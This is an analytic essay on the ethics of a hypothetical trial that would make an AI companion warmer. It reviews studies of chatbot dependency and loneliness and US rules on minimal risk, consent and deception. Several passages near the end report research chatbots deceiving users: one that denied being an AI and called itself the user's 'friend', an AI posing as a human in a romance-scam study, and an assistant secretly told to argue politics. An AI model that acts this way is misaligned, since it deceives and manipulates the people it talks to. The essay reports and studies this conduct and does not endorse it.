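Some of the goodbyes are just manners, though. People say please and thank you to chatbots, and many participants in the single-session study said goodbye too. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies a single-session rate of roughly 28%. It is also unclear how much the chatbot's warmth affected whether people said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also common at the coldest setting, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more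 negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

### Where the number needed to harm comes from

Averages don't show how many people developed a worrying pattern, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. For each participant they estimated two trends over the month, one in how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot and one in separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

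| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

The researchers treat the last row, people who missed the chatbot more while enjoying it less, as showing signs of dependency. They compared how common this was in different arms and expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, which says how many people must receive a treatment for one more to be harmed than under the comparison. The formula is

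number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the treatment − risk with the comparison).

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the researchers' odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. Emotional conversations, compared with conversations about policy, also led to one more case for every 23 people. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who had neither, a difference of about 9 points (roughly 27% against 18%).

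These figures, and the word "harm" in particular, are easy to over-read. The category depends only on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose sadness rose by one point while their enjoyment fell by one point is grouped with someone who can hardly put the phone down. No clinician examined the participants. The category included 21% of people given a cold, formal chatbot, which suggests that it reflects a good deal of ordinary fluctuation. Separation distress jumped in the last week for most people, so the category probably also includes some who were merely bored by the chatbot and a little sad that the study was over.

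The trials also made different comparisons from the invented company's, so neither number carries over directly. The 23 is for a switch from a deliberately cold chatbot to a warm one, and the 11 is for a switch from debating policy with a cold chatbot to discussing one's feelings with a warm one. The invented company compares warm with warmer, and its users discuss their feelings in both arms. Given the peak at moderate warmth, even the direction of the effect could differ.

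The estimates are also imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk, and the p-value for warmth was 0.025. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to nearly 9 points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or too high to measure. The figure of 11 is firmer, with a range of about 7 to 34. The evidence is still strong enough for an ethics board to take the risk seriously, though the estimates are much too imprecise to calculate exactly how many people would be harmed.

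### Loneliness and well-being

Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in mental health between people who used the warm and cold versions. They measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Emotional health did not differ between the two groups (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10).

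Because about 1,800 people completed the month, these null results make it unlikely that four weeks of a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one, does the average person even modest harm or much good. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who debated policy. The emotional group did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group did better, so the difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations kept participants from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between studies to which people were not randomly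 assigned.

The Replika trial also found no effect on loneliness or social health, but its evidence is much weaker. Guingrich and Graziano analysed the 155 people who completed all 21 days, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games from the *New York Times*. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more, five times what the invented company's trial could detect. The analysis also left out the 28 people who dropped out, 12 of whom had been assigned to Replika. If any of those 12 quit because the chatbot upset them, the analysis missed the people who matter most to a safety review.

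Participants who used Replika reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, though not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but participants weren't asked whose company they wanted. The stronger wish could be a good sign if the chatbot made them more eager for conversation, or a bad one if it left them feeling that something was missing.

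In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the 65 respondents from the Replika group had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, while 62% of respondents from the word-game group had kept playing Wordle. Six of the 65 were still using Replika. The researchers take this as evidence that companions are not especially habit-forming. That seems right for people who are told to try one, but people who download a companion app because they want a companion may behave differently. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, since it is designed to bring people back every day.

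Li and Dunn's trial is the most direct comparison of a chatbot with a person. Its participants had just started university, a time when many students are cut off from their old friends. The researchers built a chatbot called Sam to be an ideal friend that remembered earlier conversations, asked follow-up questions and shared in good news. They expected Sam to do about as well as a random fellow student, Li says in Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* But according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted each other and by only about 2% among those who texted Sam. Students who wrote one sentence a day in a diary had the same 2% drop.

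Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, and Li calls it a "digital painkiller". They also used it, sending more than ten messages a day on average. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed less empathy to Sam than to one another. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a real friend, and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details.

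Sam did not harm students on average, and the researchers warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier. But the students who got Sam were worse off than they would have been with a human partner. A trial can disadvantage people in this way without injuring them, and an ethics board would notice it only by asking what participants might otherwise have been doing. Dunn adds that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone, than for students, who have plenty of people around them.

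### A result that changed on revision

The best-known trial is the one by MIT and OpenAI, and its reported findings have changed. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations came with slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations came with more dependence among heavy users.

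In the revised paper of October 2025, which covers the same 981 participants, the researchers found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They did find differences between conditions in how people and chatbots talked.

This is a reason to be cautious about early results. The trial had nine conditions and four outcomes, and the first version of the paper also looked at how each effect varied with daily use. With so many comparisons and only about 109 people in each condition, some patterns could appear by chance. A company that read the March paper might have concluded that an engaging voice protects its users, or that personal topics make them lonely. The revised paper supports neither conclusion, but it doesn't show that voice and topic are harmless, since effects too small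 for the trial to detect could still matter across millions of users.

Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes because, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, it had no chatbot-free group. The season, the news or the experience of answering weekly surveys could also have caused them.

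### Why heavy use is not a treatment

One finding survived the revision. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The trial did not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants were assigned at random to speak or type and to particular topics, but chose for themselves how long to use the chatbot. News coverage often presented the finding as the main result of a randomized trial, which wrongly suggests that the trial had shown heavy use to be harmful.

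If someone's relationship ends in the second week of a trial, they may feel lonely, see fewer friends and talk to the chatbot every night. Heavy use would then go with loneliness in the data, although the breakup caused both. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't correct for this, because the breakup came later. Fang has warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

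There is evidence that loneliness drives chatbot use. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly. Those who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. After using chatbots more, people also tended to report further isolation, so the influence may run in both directions. The researchers accounted for breakups, house moves and other major events, but could not account for everything that makes a person both lonely and inclined to talk to a machine.

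Researchers have to assign chatbot use to isolate its effects, and Zhao and colleagues came closest to doing this. They recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. The two-week group also reported meeting more people in person. Some participants said theyiasked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for.

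The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day, though it was larger for people who had held an account for longer. If heavy use caused loneliness, one would expect the heaviest users to benefit most, so this result is evidence against a simple causal reading of the link between the two. The evidence is only moderate because participants estimated their own daily time and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

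The deactivation result also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and many people expect a break from technology to do them good. They could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI for two weeks, compared with $5.71 for one day. This may partly explain why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues corrected for the uneven losses and got similar estimates. A more serious problem is that the two-week group later reported using AI much less than the others, but ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference. If people's answers about their AI use were biased, their answers about loneliness may have been too.

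The invented company would face the same problem. After four weeks it will have a log of every user's hours, and someone will want to know whether the warmer version harmed heavy users. Comparing heavy users between the two arms could mislead, because the warmer version may itself turn some people into heavy users. The two groups would then contain different kinds of people, and the benefit of randomizing would be lost. The company could avoid this by grouping people by how much they used the app before the trial began.

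### The people these trials left out

The trials make a large average harm to well-being within a month unlikely for adult volunteers who talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes a day. They provide much less evidence about rare, severe harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could press a button during any conversation to report harm, and they used it only for technical faults. But even if none of 1,996 people reports a serious problem, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 665 by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of people observed), or about 3,000 people among two million users. The button also couldn't record what participants did after they closed the chat.

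Neither of the two trials that state an age range included children. Kirk and colleagues recruited people aged 18 and over, and Guingrich and Graziano's participants were between 18 and 72. This is understandable, as an ethics board would want strong reasons before letting researchers make a chatbot more attractive to a 14-year-old. But Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, and lawsuits over the deaths of young users are part of the reason people are worried. The invented company admits only adults, so the trials provide some evidence about its users' age group.

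None of the five teams set out to study people in crisis, although trials of chatbots built for therapy do enrol patients, under closer supervision. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships. However, the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have shown up, and the question measured the strength of the chatbot's effect on their social lives, whether good or bad. Kirk and colleagues say that their results describe a general population and that some vulnerable users may come to real harm.

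The largest gap for the company is that none of the five trials changed the manner of a companion that participants already knew and cared about, which is what the company plans to do to 2,000 people. In the UK trial, only about 80 participants (4%) already used AI for companionship or support every day, or about 16 at each level of warmth, and any attachment they had was to a different chatbot. Zhao and colleagues did take AI away from established users, but relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they collected.

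## How risky is an experiment on attachment?

An ethics board has to judge a trial's risk before it starts. The Common Rule gives boards one main threshold for this, minimal risk. A study counts as minimal risk if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter "in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* says that taking a small blood sample from a healthy person for research is no riskier than taking one at a check-up.

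If a study is below the threshold, one experienced reviewer can often approve it in place of the full board, and the board may be able to waive consent. The definition concerns the risk to each participant, so a trial with 4,000 people counts as no riskier than the same trial with 40, although it may harm a hundred times as many.

Studies that use only questionnaires usually pass ethics review. The University of Chicago's *Notification of Exempt Determination* (2025) classed even a survey of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder about chatbot use as minimal risk and exempt from further review. The invented company's weekly questionnaires would be about as mild, so the risk in its trial comes from the companion.

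### The exemption for benign interventions

The Common Rule also exempts some experiments from full ethics review. Section 46.104(d)(3) covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do significant lasting harm. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The US Social Security Administration follows the same rule and lists its examples, which include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions.

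SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on human research, wrote a guide to the exemption (HHS, 2017). The guide is only a recommendation, but it clarifies vague words such as "brief". The table applies the exemption's conditions to a ten-minute chat, a four-week trial with volunteers who are new to the chatbot, and a change to someone's companion of two years.

| Condition | Ten-minute chat | Four-week trial | Change to a two-year companion |
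|---|---|---|---|
| All participants are adults | Easy to meet | Easy to meet | Depends on how well the app checks ages |
| Participants agree in advance, including to any deception | Met if researchers ask | Met if researchers ask | Old terms of service are not enough |
| The intervention is communication, a task, or a change to the person's surroundings | Met | Met | Met |
| Data come from answers, participants' own entries, or recordings | Met | Met for questionnaires and chats | Doubtful for automatic logs of use |
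| The intervention takes a few hours at most, on a single day | Met | Not met | Not met |
| It is harmless and has no significant lasting ill effect | Very likely | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Researchers expect no offence or embarrassment | Met for most scripts | Met for most scripts | Doubtful if the companion turns cold |
| Data are anonymous or harmless if disclosed, or a board checks the privacy protections | Easy to meet | Probably needs the board's check | Probably needs the board's check |

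The exemption requires a lighter form of agreement than informed consent. SACHRP accepts that people have agreed if they know researchers will collect data while they do a task on a computer. But they must know they are in a study, and someone who clicked through an app's terms two years ago doesn't.

The time limit is the hardest condition for companion trials to meet. The MIT and OpenAI trial required at least five minutes a day for 28 days, or 140 minutes in total, which would fit the limit in one afternoon but not over four weeks. SACHRP applies the limit even to studies it considers benign. One of its examples is a study that plays music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks, which it says is too long to count as brief.

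There is evidence that how long people use a companion chatbot matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher after a month, on a 100-point scale, than people with cold ones. In the single-session study, the researchers found no such difference a month later. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) warns that harmful reliance can develop quickly, and recommends safeguards beyond the right to withdraw.

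A short study can also fail to qualify for the exemption. In another of SACHRP's examples, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team always rejects them. They have agreed to take part and know that the researchers are withholding something. SACHRP still denies the exemption, because the study is designed to make people feel rejected and many would feel ashamed or humiliated, even after learning the truth. An experiment that made a familiar companion distant would be similar. The invented company plans to make its companion warmer, but users who grow fond of the warmer version may feel something similar when they get the old one back.

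So only the ten-minute chat can qualify for the exemption. A board would have to review the other two, and it might still decide that they are minimal risk.

### Whose daily life?

The definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life counts. The National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) traces the omission to a disagreement at the start. The commission behind the Belmont Report wanted a single standard based on the general population. In 1981, after public comment, HHS wrote in the preamble to its regulations that minimal risk meant the risks in "the daily lives of the subjects of the research". It put neither version into the rule itself. (The separate rule for research on prisoners does name a baseline, "healthy persons", as the text in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, shows.)

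The US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls the reading based on the study's own population the "relative standard". It has some appeal in the invented case. Someone who has talked to an affectionate companion every night for two years is already exposed to whatever effects that has. The trial changes only how affectionate the companion is, and it seems odd to treat four weeks of slightly more warmth as a hazard when the user would have spent those weeks with a warm chatbot anyway.

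This argument is right that a board should count only the harm the trial adds, but it doesn't follow that the board should judge that harm against the risk companion users already face. The relative standard uses this existing risk twice, once to make the trial's contribution look small and again to raise the amount of harm that counts as acceptable.

The National Research Council reports a growing consensus that the relative standard is unfair, because it lets researchers expose people to more risk if their lives are already riskier. The objection is stronger for a companion app, because the company helped to create the daily life used as the baseline. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study was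 observational and lost most of its participants, so it doesn't establish that the app caused the lower well-being. If it did, the relative standard would let the company expose users to more risk the more its app had harmed them, and still call that risk minimal.

In a 2008 letter to HHS, SACHRP proposed a better way to account for who the participants are. It recommended a fixed threshold based on risks familiar to "the average person", but said boards should consider participants' vulnerability, resilience and experience when estimating how much harm a study might do. SACHRP's *Guidance on assessing minimal risk* (2007) gives the example of an interview about end-of-life decisions. The interview might exceed minimal risk for newly diagnosed cancer patients or recently bereaved relatives, but not for people whose experience as patients makes the subject less upsetting.

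Long-standing companion users could resemble either group. The limited evidence suggests that they are more at risk, although knowing their chatbot's habits may help them cope with a change that would unsettle a beginner. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on the chatbot at the end of it, but the result was exploratory and prior use was not randomized. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people who already used chatbots for emotional support, and describe in *Engagement-Optimized Care* how model updates can destabilise an established relationship. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* lists model updates, distress and inappropriate reliance among the risks a board may need to assess.

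The fixed threshold also has a weakness, because daily life changes. Warm chatbots are already common, and Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. A company could argue that some dependence on technology is now part of average life, and that a little more is within the normal range.

The National Research Council recommended defining the general population as healthy people living in safe environments, so that a hazard would not become acceptable merely by becoming common. That definition would help here, but boards would still have to decide whether an app designed to keep people talking is a safe environment, and they have little guidance.

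The company's trial would probably count as minimal risk under the relative standard, so it could qualify for a quick review and perhaps a waiver of consent. Whether it counts as minimal risk under the fixed standard depends on how many people the warmer version would harm and how badly.

### How many people might the warmer version harm?

The number needed to harm from Kirk and colleagues' trial allows a rough estimate:

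extra cases = people in the warmer arm / number needed to harm

The warmer arm will contain 2,000 people over the four waves. If the number needed to harm is 23, about 87 more of them would develop the dependency pattern (missing the chatbot more while liking it less) than if they had used the comparison version. If it is 11, about 182 more would. In a single wave of 500, the increase would be about 22 or 45 people.

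These figures are useful for planning but are not predictions, because Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones. The two groups were 1.5 apart on average on their scale. If the company's two versions, both warm, were only 0.5 apart and harm rose in proportion to warmth, there would be about 29 extra cases instead of 87. But since attachment peaked at moderate warmth, the number could be near zero, or the warmer version could prevent some cases. The number could also be higher than 87, because the company's users are already attached to their companions.

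The dependency pattern isn't a diagnosis either. It was common even with cold chatbots, so the company should expect several hundred people in each arm to show it. The company could estimate how many extra cases there were by comparing the arms, but it could never tell which users they were. If it owes help to the people it has harmed, it would have to offer that help to everyone who shows the pattern.

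Whether a chance of about 4% exceeds minimal risk depends on how the pattern affects the people who show it. If most of them are a little sad for a few days, the trial is no worse than finishing a good television series, but if many can't stop using an app they no longer enjoy, the risk is well beyond what people accept in an ordinary month.

The National Research Council warns that boards tend to overestimate risk, overreacting to grave harms that are very unlikely and to likely harms that are slight. It quotes Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who later defended the Facebook experiment, on boards that plan for an "eggshell" participant and treat the risk to the most fragile person imaginable as the risk to everyone. A board would make this mistake if it rejected the company's trial because one user might conceivably fall into a crisis.

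The main worry about the trial is a moderately severe and moderately common harm, such as a dependence that lasts for months in a few people out of a hundred. Existing trials don't rule this out for established users. A review board would therefore do best to treat the trial as more than minimal risk, at least until it has seen results from the first wave. It could still approve the trial, since boards regularly approve studies above that threshold after a full review and with the participants' consent.

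### Whom should the company leave out?

A company that wants to lower the risk can exclude the users most likely to come to harm, such as those who are very lonely or depressed. This protects them during the trial, but the company won't learn how the warmer version affects them, and they may well be the people who use it most once it is on sale. If the trial shows no harm to cheerful, sociable users, the company might wrongly conclude that the warmer version is safe for everyone.

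Recent studies differ widely in whom they exclude. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of mental-health chatbots modelled on their own users, had strict screening. Its researchers screened 1,300 people and found 271 (20.8%) eligible. They excluded some people for safety, and others because they had no current mental-health concerns or strongly opposed using AI for them. Kirk and colleagues wanted a sample that matched the UK population, and the exclusions they describe were for failing checks of attention or engagement. Guingrich and Graziano report no exclusions on mental-health grounds in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked participants about 13 conditions at the start, and could compare more and less vulnerable people only because they had included both.

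Screening by diagnosis still leaves a good deal of vulnerability in a sample. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 people who had used role-play companions before, excluding anyone with a serious mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment. Participants used a companion for a week and then stopped for a week. Questionnaires still identified three groups with raised levels of problems such as depression, loneliness or social anxiety. People in these groups felt some relief while using the companion, but in some cases their depressive symptoms got worse after they stopped. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that stopping was the cause.

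Screening for loneliness, the obvious precaution, may also miss many of the people whom a chatbot affects most. In the Replika trial, participants' loneliness on the first day was almost unrelated to how humanlike they later found the chatbot (a correlation of 0.03). Their wish for company, support and someone to talk to predicted this much better (0.40), and people who found the chatbot more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. Most of them thought the effects were good, so these aren't predictors of harm.

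People can't always report their own attachment. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" A screening questionnaire given a week earlier would have missed this person.

The invented company has an advantage over researchers who recruit strangers, because a user it excludes keeps their current companion. It could exclude people who are in crisis or severely depressed from the whole trial, start with less vulnerable users in the first wave, and admit lonelier and mildly depressed users later if the early results are reassuring. The first wave would provide little evidence of how lonelier users would react, so the company would need to monitor them more closely when they joined. If a screening questionnaire shows that a user is severely depressed, the company has a duty to do more than mark the person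 as ineligible.

### What the rules require for minors

Researchers can't use the exemption for benign interventions in studies of children, even for a ten-minute chat. They normally need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement (assent), although a board can waive these in some cases. The baseline for minimal risk is also stricter. In advice to HHS, SACHRP interpreted minimal risk for children as the risks that normal, healthy children meet while living in safe environments. Under that interpretation, the limit would be no higher for a teenager who already spends every evening with a companion app.

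A board can approve a study that poses more than minimal risk to a child if it offers the child a prospect of direct benefit. Without that prospect, the board can ordinarily approve only a "minor increase over minimal risk", and the study must promise important knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has. The National Academies' *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) examines this category in detail. A trial of a warmer companion would fit poorly under either rule, because Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to adults' mental health from a month of using a warm chatbot, and most teenagers who use chatbots have no relevant disorder to study.

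These limits leave a large gap in knowledge. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Researchers can study these teenagers safely by showing them conversations instead of giving them a companion. For *I am here for you* (2025), parents consented and passed a link to their adolescents, who assented and read two scripted chats in random order, one with a chatbot that behaved like a friend and one with a chatbot that was open about being a machine. The friendly style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. The survey took about 15 minutes and carried very little risk, but it can only show which adolescents a warm chatbot attracts, not how using one for a month affects them.

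A trial that makes a companion less warm might be easier to justify. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a warm companion and randomly give some of them a more reserved version, which might benefit them directly by reducing their dependence. But a teenager attached to the companion might experience the change as a rejection, so a board would have to weigh that distress against a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

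## What must participants be told, and what may be withheld?

A board can approve the hypothetical trial as a study with more than minimal risk if the participants know what they are agreeing to. The company has one good reason to withhold some information, which is that people who know a questionnaire is about dependence may answer it differently. How much it may withhold depends on the rules for consent and on how well explaining the study afterwards can make up for what participants weren't told.

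### What valid consent contains

The current text of the Common Rule, in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026), lists what researchers must tell people before they join a study:

- that it is research, what it is for, how long it lasts and what participants will do
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts
- any benefits to participants or to others
- the alternatives to taking part, which here means keeping the current companion
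- how far the researchers will keep records confidential, and whether they may reuse the data
- if the risk is more than minimal, whether people who come to harm will get treatment or compensation
- whom to contact with questions or complaints
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving carries no penalty

The consent form has to open with a short summary of the main reasons for and against joining. SACHRP complained to HHS that many review boards insist on sentences such as "the only alternative is not to participate in this research", which add length and may make the form less effective.

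Ordinary terms of service, like Facebook's, leave out nearly everything on the list. Even terms that described the trial in full would be inadequate, because users must accept them to keep the app, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years can't freely refuse if that means losing it. The company therefore has to ask about the trial separately and let users who refuse keep their companion exactly as it was. The request should also come from the company, on a plain screen. If the companion told a lonely user how much it would like them to join, the company would be recruiting them through the same attachment it is studying.

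### Would people answer differently if they knew?

If the company tells everyone that it is measuring dependence, some people will be embarrassed to admit that they need a chatbot and will give themselves lower scores. This matters less than one might expect, because the company is interested in the difference between the two arms, and both have read the same text. If everyone lowers their score by half a point, the difference stays the same.

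The main problem arises when participants can tell which arm they are in. Long-standing users may well notice that their companion has become more affectionate. They may then report the dependence that the consent form led them to expect, or play it down more than other participants do. The company can't prevent this, but it can ask participants at the end which version they think they had. It can also compare their reports of dependence with their behaviour, such as how soon they return to the app after a day away.

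A warning may also protect people, because a participant who has read that warmth can foster dependence may keep a little distance. The trial would then understate how dependent users become when the company releases the warmer version without a warning. This is a drawback of openness, but if a few sentences of warning do reduce dependence, the company should show them to everyone.

People can also recognise an attempt to influence them and still be influenced. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, some participants talked once to a chatbot that argued openly against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a comparison group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn, but they still moved 0.36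 standard deviations towards its side. This is only indirect evidence, because an opinion on economic policy isn't an attachment, but it counts against the assumption that an effect disappears once people notice the influence.

### Four degrees of openness

In the most open design, researchers tell participants everything, including which version of the chatbot they have. This misleads nobody, but people with the warmer version know what effects to look for in themselves, and the others know they are missing out on it.

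Drug trials usually withhold less than this. Doctors describe the treatments being compared and explain that they are assigned at random, but don't reveal who got which until the end. The company could likewise describe both versions and withhold only the assignment. Participants would then know what they weren't being told. This needs no special permission, because they would still receive everything on the Common Rule's list.

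In authorized deception, people agree in advance that the researchers will mislead them or leave them unaware of what the study is about. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* states that the exemption for these interventions allows deception only on this condition. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explain that such studies can be exempt because the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy. This reasoning works for an hour of puzzles, where a volunteer can guess roughly how far the deception might go. But a companion user who agrees that "some details may be missing" is unlikely to guess that the company has redesigned the companion in a way that might make them dependent on it.

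A board can grant a waiver, the least open option, which lets researchers proceed without consent. It can also grant an alteration, which drops or changes particular items on the list. The invented trial is too long for the exemption, so misleading its participants about the purpose would require an alteration, even if they had agreed to be misled.

### Could the company get a waiver?

Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule requires a study to meet the same five conditions whether it waives or alters informed consent. Four of them predate the rule's 2017 revision and appear in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*. The revision added the fifth, on identifiable information, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* by COGR, an association of research universities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now applies five matching criteria to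 minimal-risk clinical investigations.

| Condition | The invented trial |
|---|---|
| The study poses no more than minimal risk | Not met, at least until the first wave has shown little harm |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Not met, since the company can ask users in the app |
| Researchers who use identifiable information could not practicably do without it | Probably met, since the company has to link each person's weekly answers, though it doesn't need names |
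| The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare | Doubtful, since some users may be trying to cut down and would want to refuse |
| Where appropriate, participants get further relevant information afterwards | Easy to meet, since the company knows which accounts it changed |

The company will probably argue hardest about practicability, and its argument has some merit. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. At that rate, the company couldn't enroll the one in 500 users it needs even if it invited all two million. But the researchers asked strangers to use a new chatbot for about three months, whereas the company can invite people who already use its app. If one in 20 agrees, it needs to invite only 80,000.

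The company could also object that volunteers differ from other users, which does limit how far the results apply to everyone else. But this doesn't bias the comparison between the arms, because the volunteers are still assigned at random. The company can check its own records to see whether volunteers used the app more or less than other users before the trial.

Another board might be more lenient, since boards struggle to interpret the waiver criteria, according to SACHRP's advice to HHS. But if a study fails the first condition, researchers can't get a waiver or mislead people about the study's purpose. Even with an alteration of consent, they must still give people the information a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. Most people would want to know that a company was about to change how affectionate their companion is. That leaves the two more open designs,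 and withholding the assignment gives the fairer comparison.

### What three studies kept from their participants

Researchers have withheld more than this in recent studies, with their boards' approval. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance scams, in which criminals build an online relationship and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Their participants texted two partners for a week, one a person and the other a language model posing as one. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, gave people a chatbot companion called Day for about a month and then showed them its hidden instructions. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 1,422 people an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

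| | Gressel and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 completed the week | 22 | 3,160 in three arms |
| What they knew | That the study was about online relationships, and that researchers could not disclose everything | That Day was an AI that mimics people, and that others might read the chats | The length and pay, and that they might meet persuasive information |
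| What researchers hid | That one partner was an AI, and that both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks | Day's conversational strategies and its profile of each user | That the assistant had instructions to argue, on what topic and for which side |
| Board's decision | Approved as minimal risk | Approved | Exempt, according to boards at Yale and Columbia |
| Debriefing | In the exit survey, in two steps, with the option to delete data | In a 40-minute interview, with the option to withdraw data | None described |

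Gressel and colleagues give four reasons for their board's approval: the risk was no greater than in everyday messaging, where people can't be sure who is writing; telling participants about the AI would have ruined the study; no honest alternative would have worked; and participants would get an immediate debriefing. The second and third are convincing, because the researchers wanted to know whether an AI can win the trust of people who aren't expecting one. The first is weak, because strangers online seldom follow a scammer's playbook, with a "sick day" scheduled for the fourth day to arouse sympathy. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason to trust them that they wouldn't have with a stranger messaging them on WhatsApp.

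The study had a serious purpose, since such scams ruin people and the AI proved more effective than trained humans. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The researchers kept the study to a week to limit attachment. A company that wants to know whether warmth improves its product has less justification for withholding as much from participants.

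Yun and colleagues told participants in the consent form that Day, the chatbot in their study, was an AI, but they also prompted it to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it was not an AI but "your friend". She evidently knew it was an AI, and few people would have believed the denial. But participants read the form only once, and over a month of friendly conversation a chatbot can contradict it many times. The invented company should therefore have both versions of its companion confirm, whenever a user asks, that they are software and that a trial is under way.

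Velez and colleagues told participants what kind of influence they might meet, but not where it would come from. This was more than Facebook told anyone. About 60% of the people with the secretly persuasive assistant ever saw it mention basic income. They were only slightly more likely than others to feel that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations), so the general warning didn't enable most of them to recognise the persuasion. The effect on their opinions was tiny (0.034 standard deviations).

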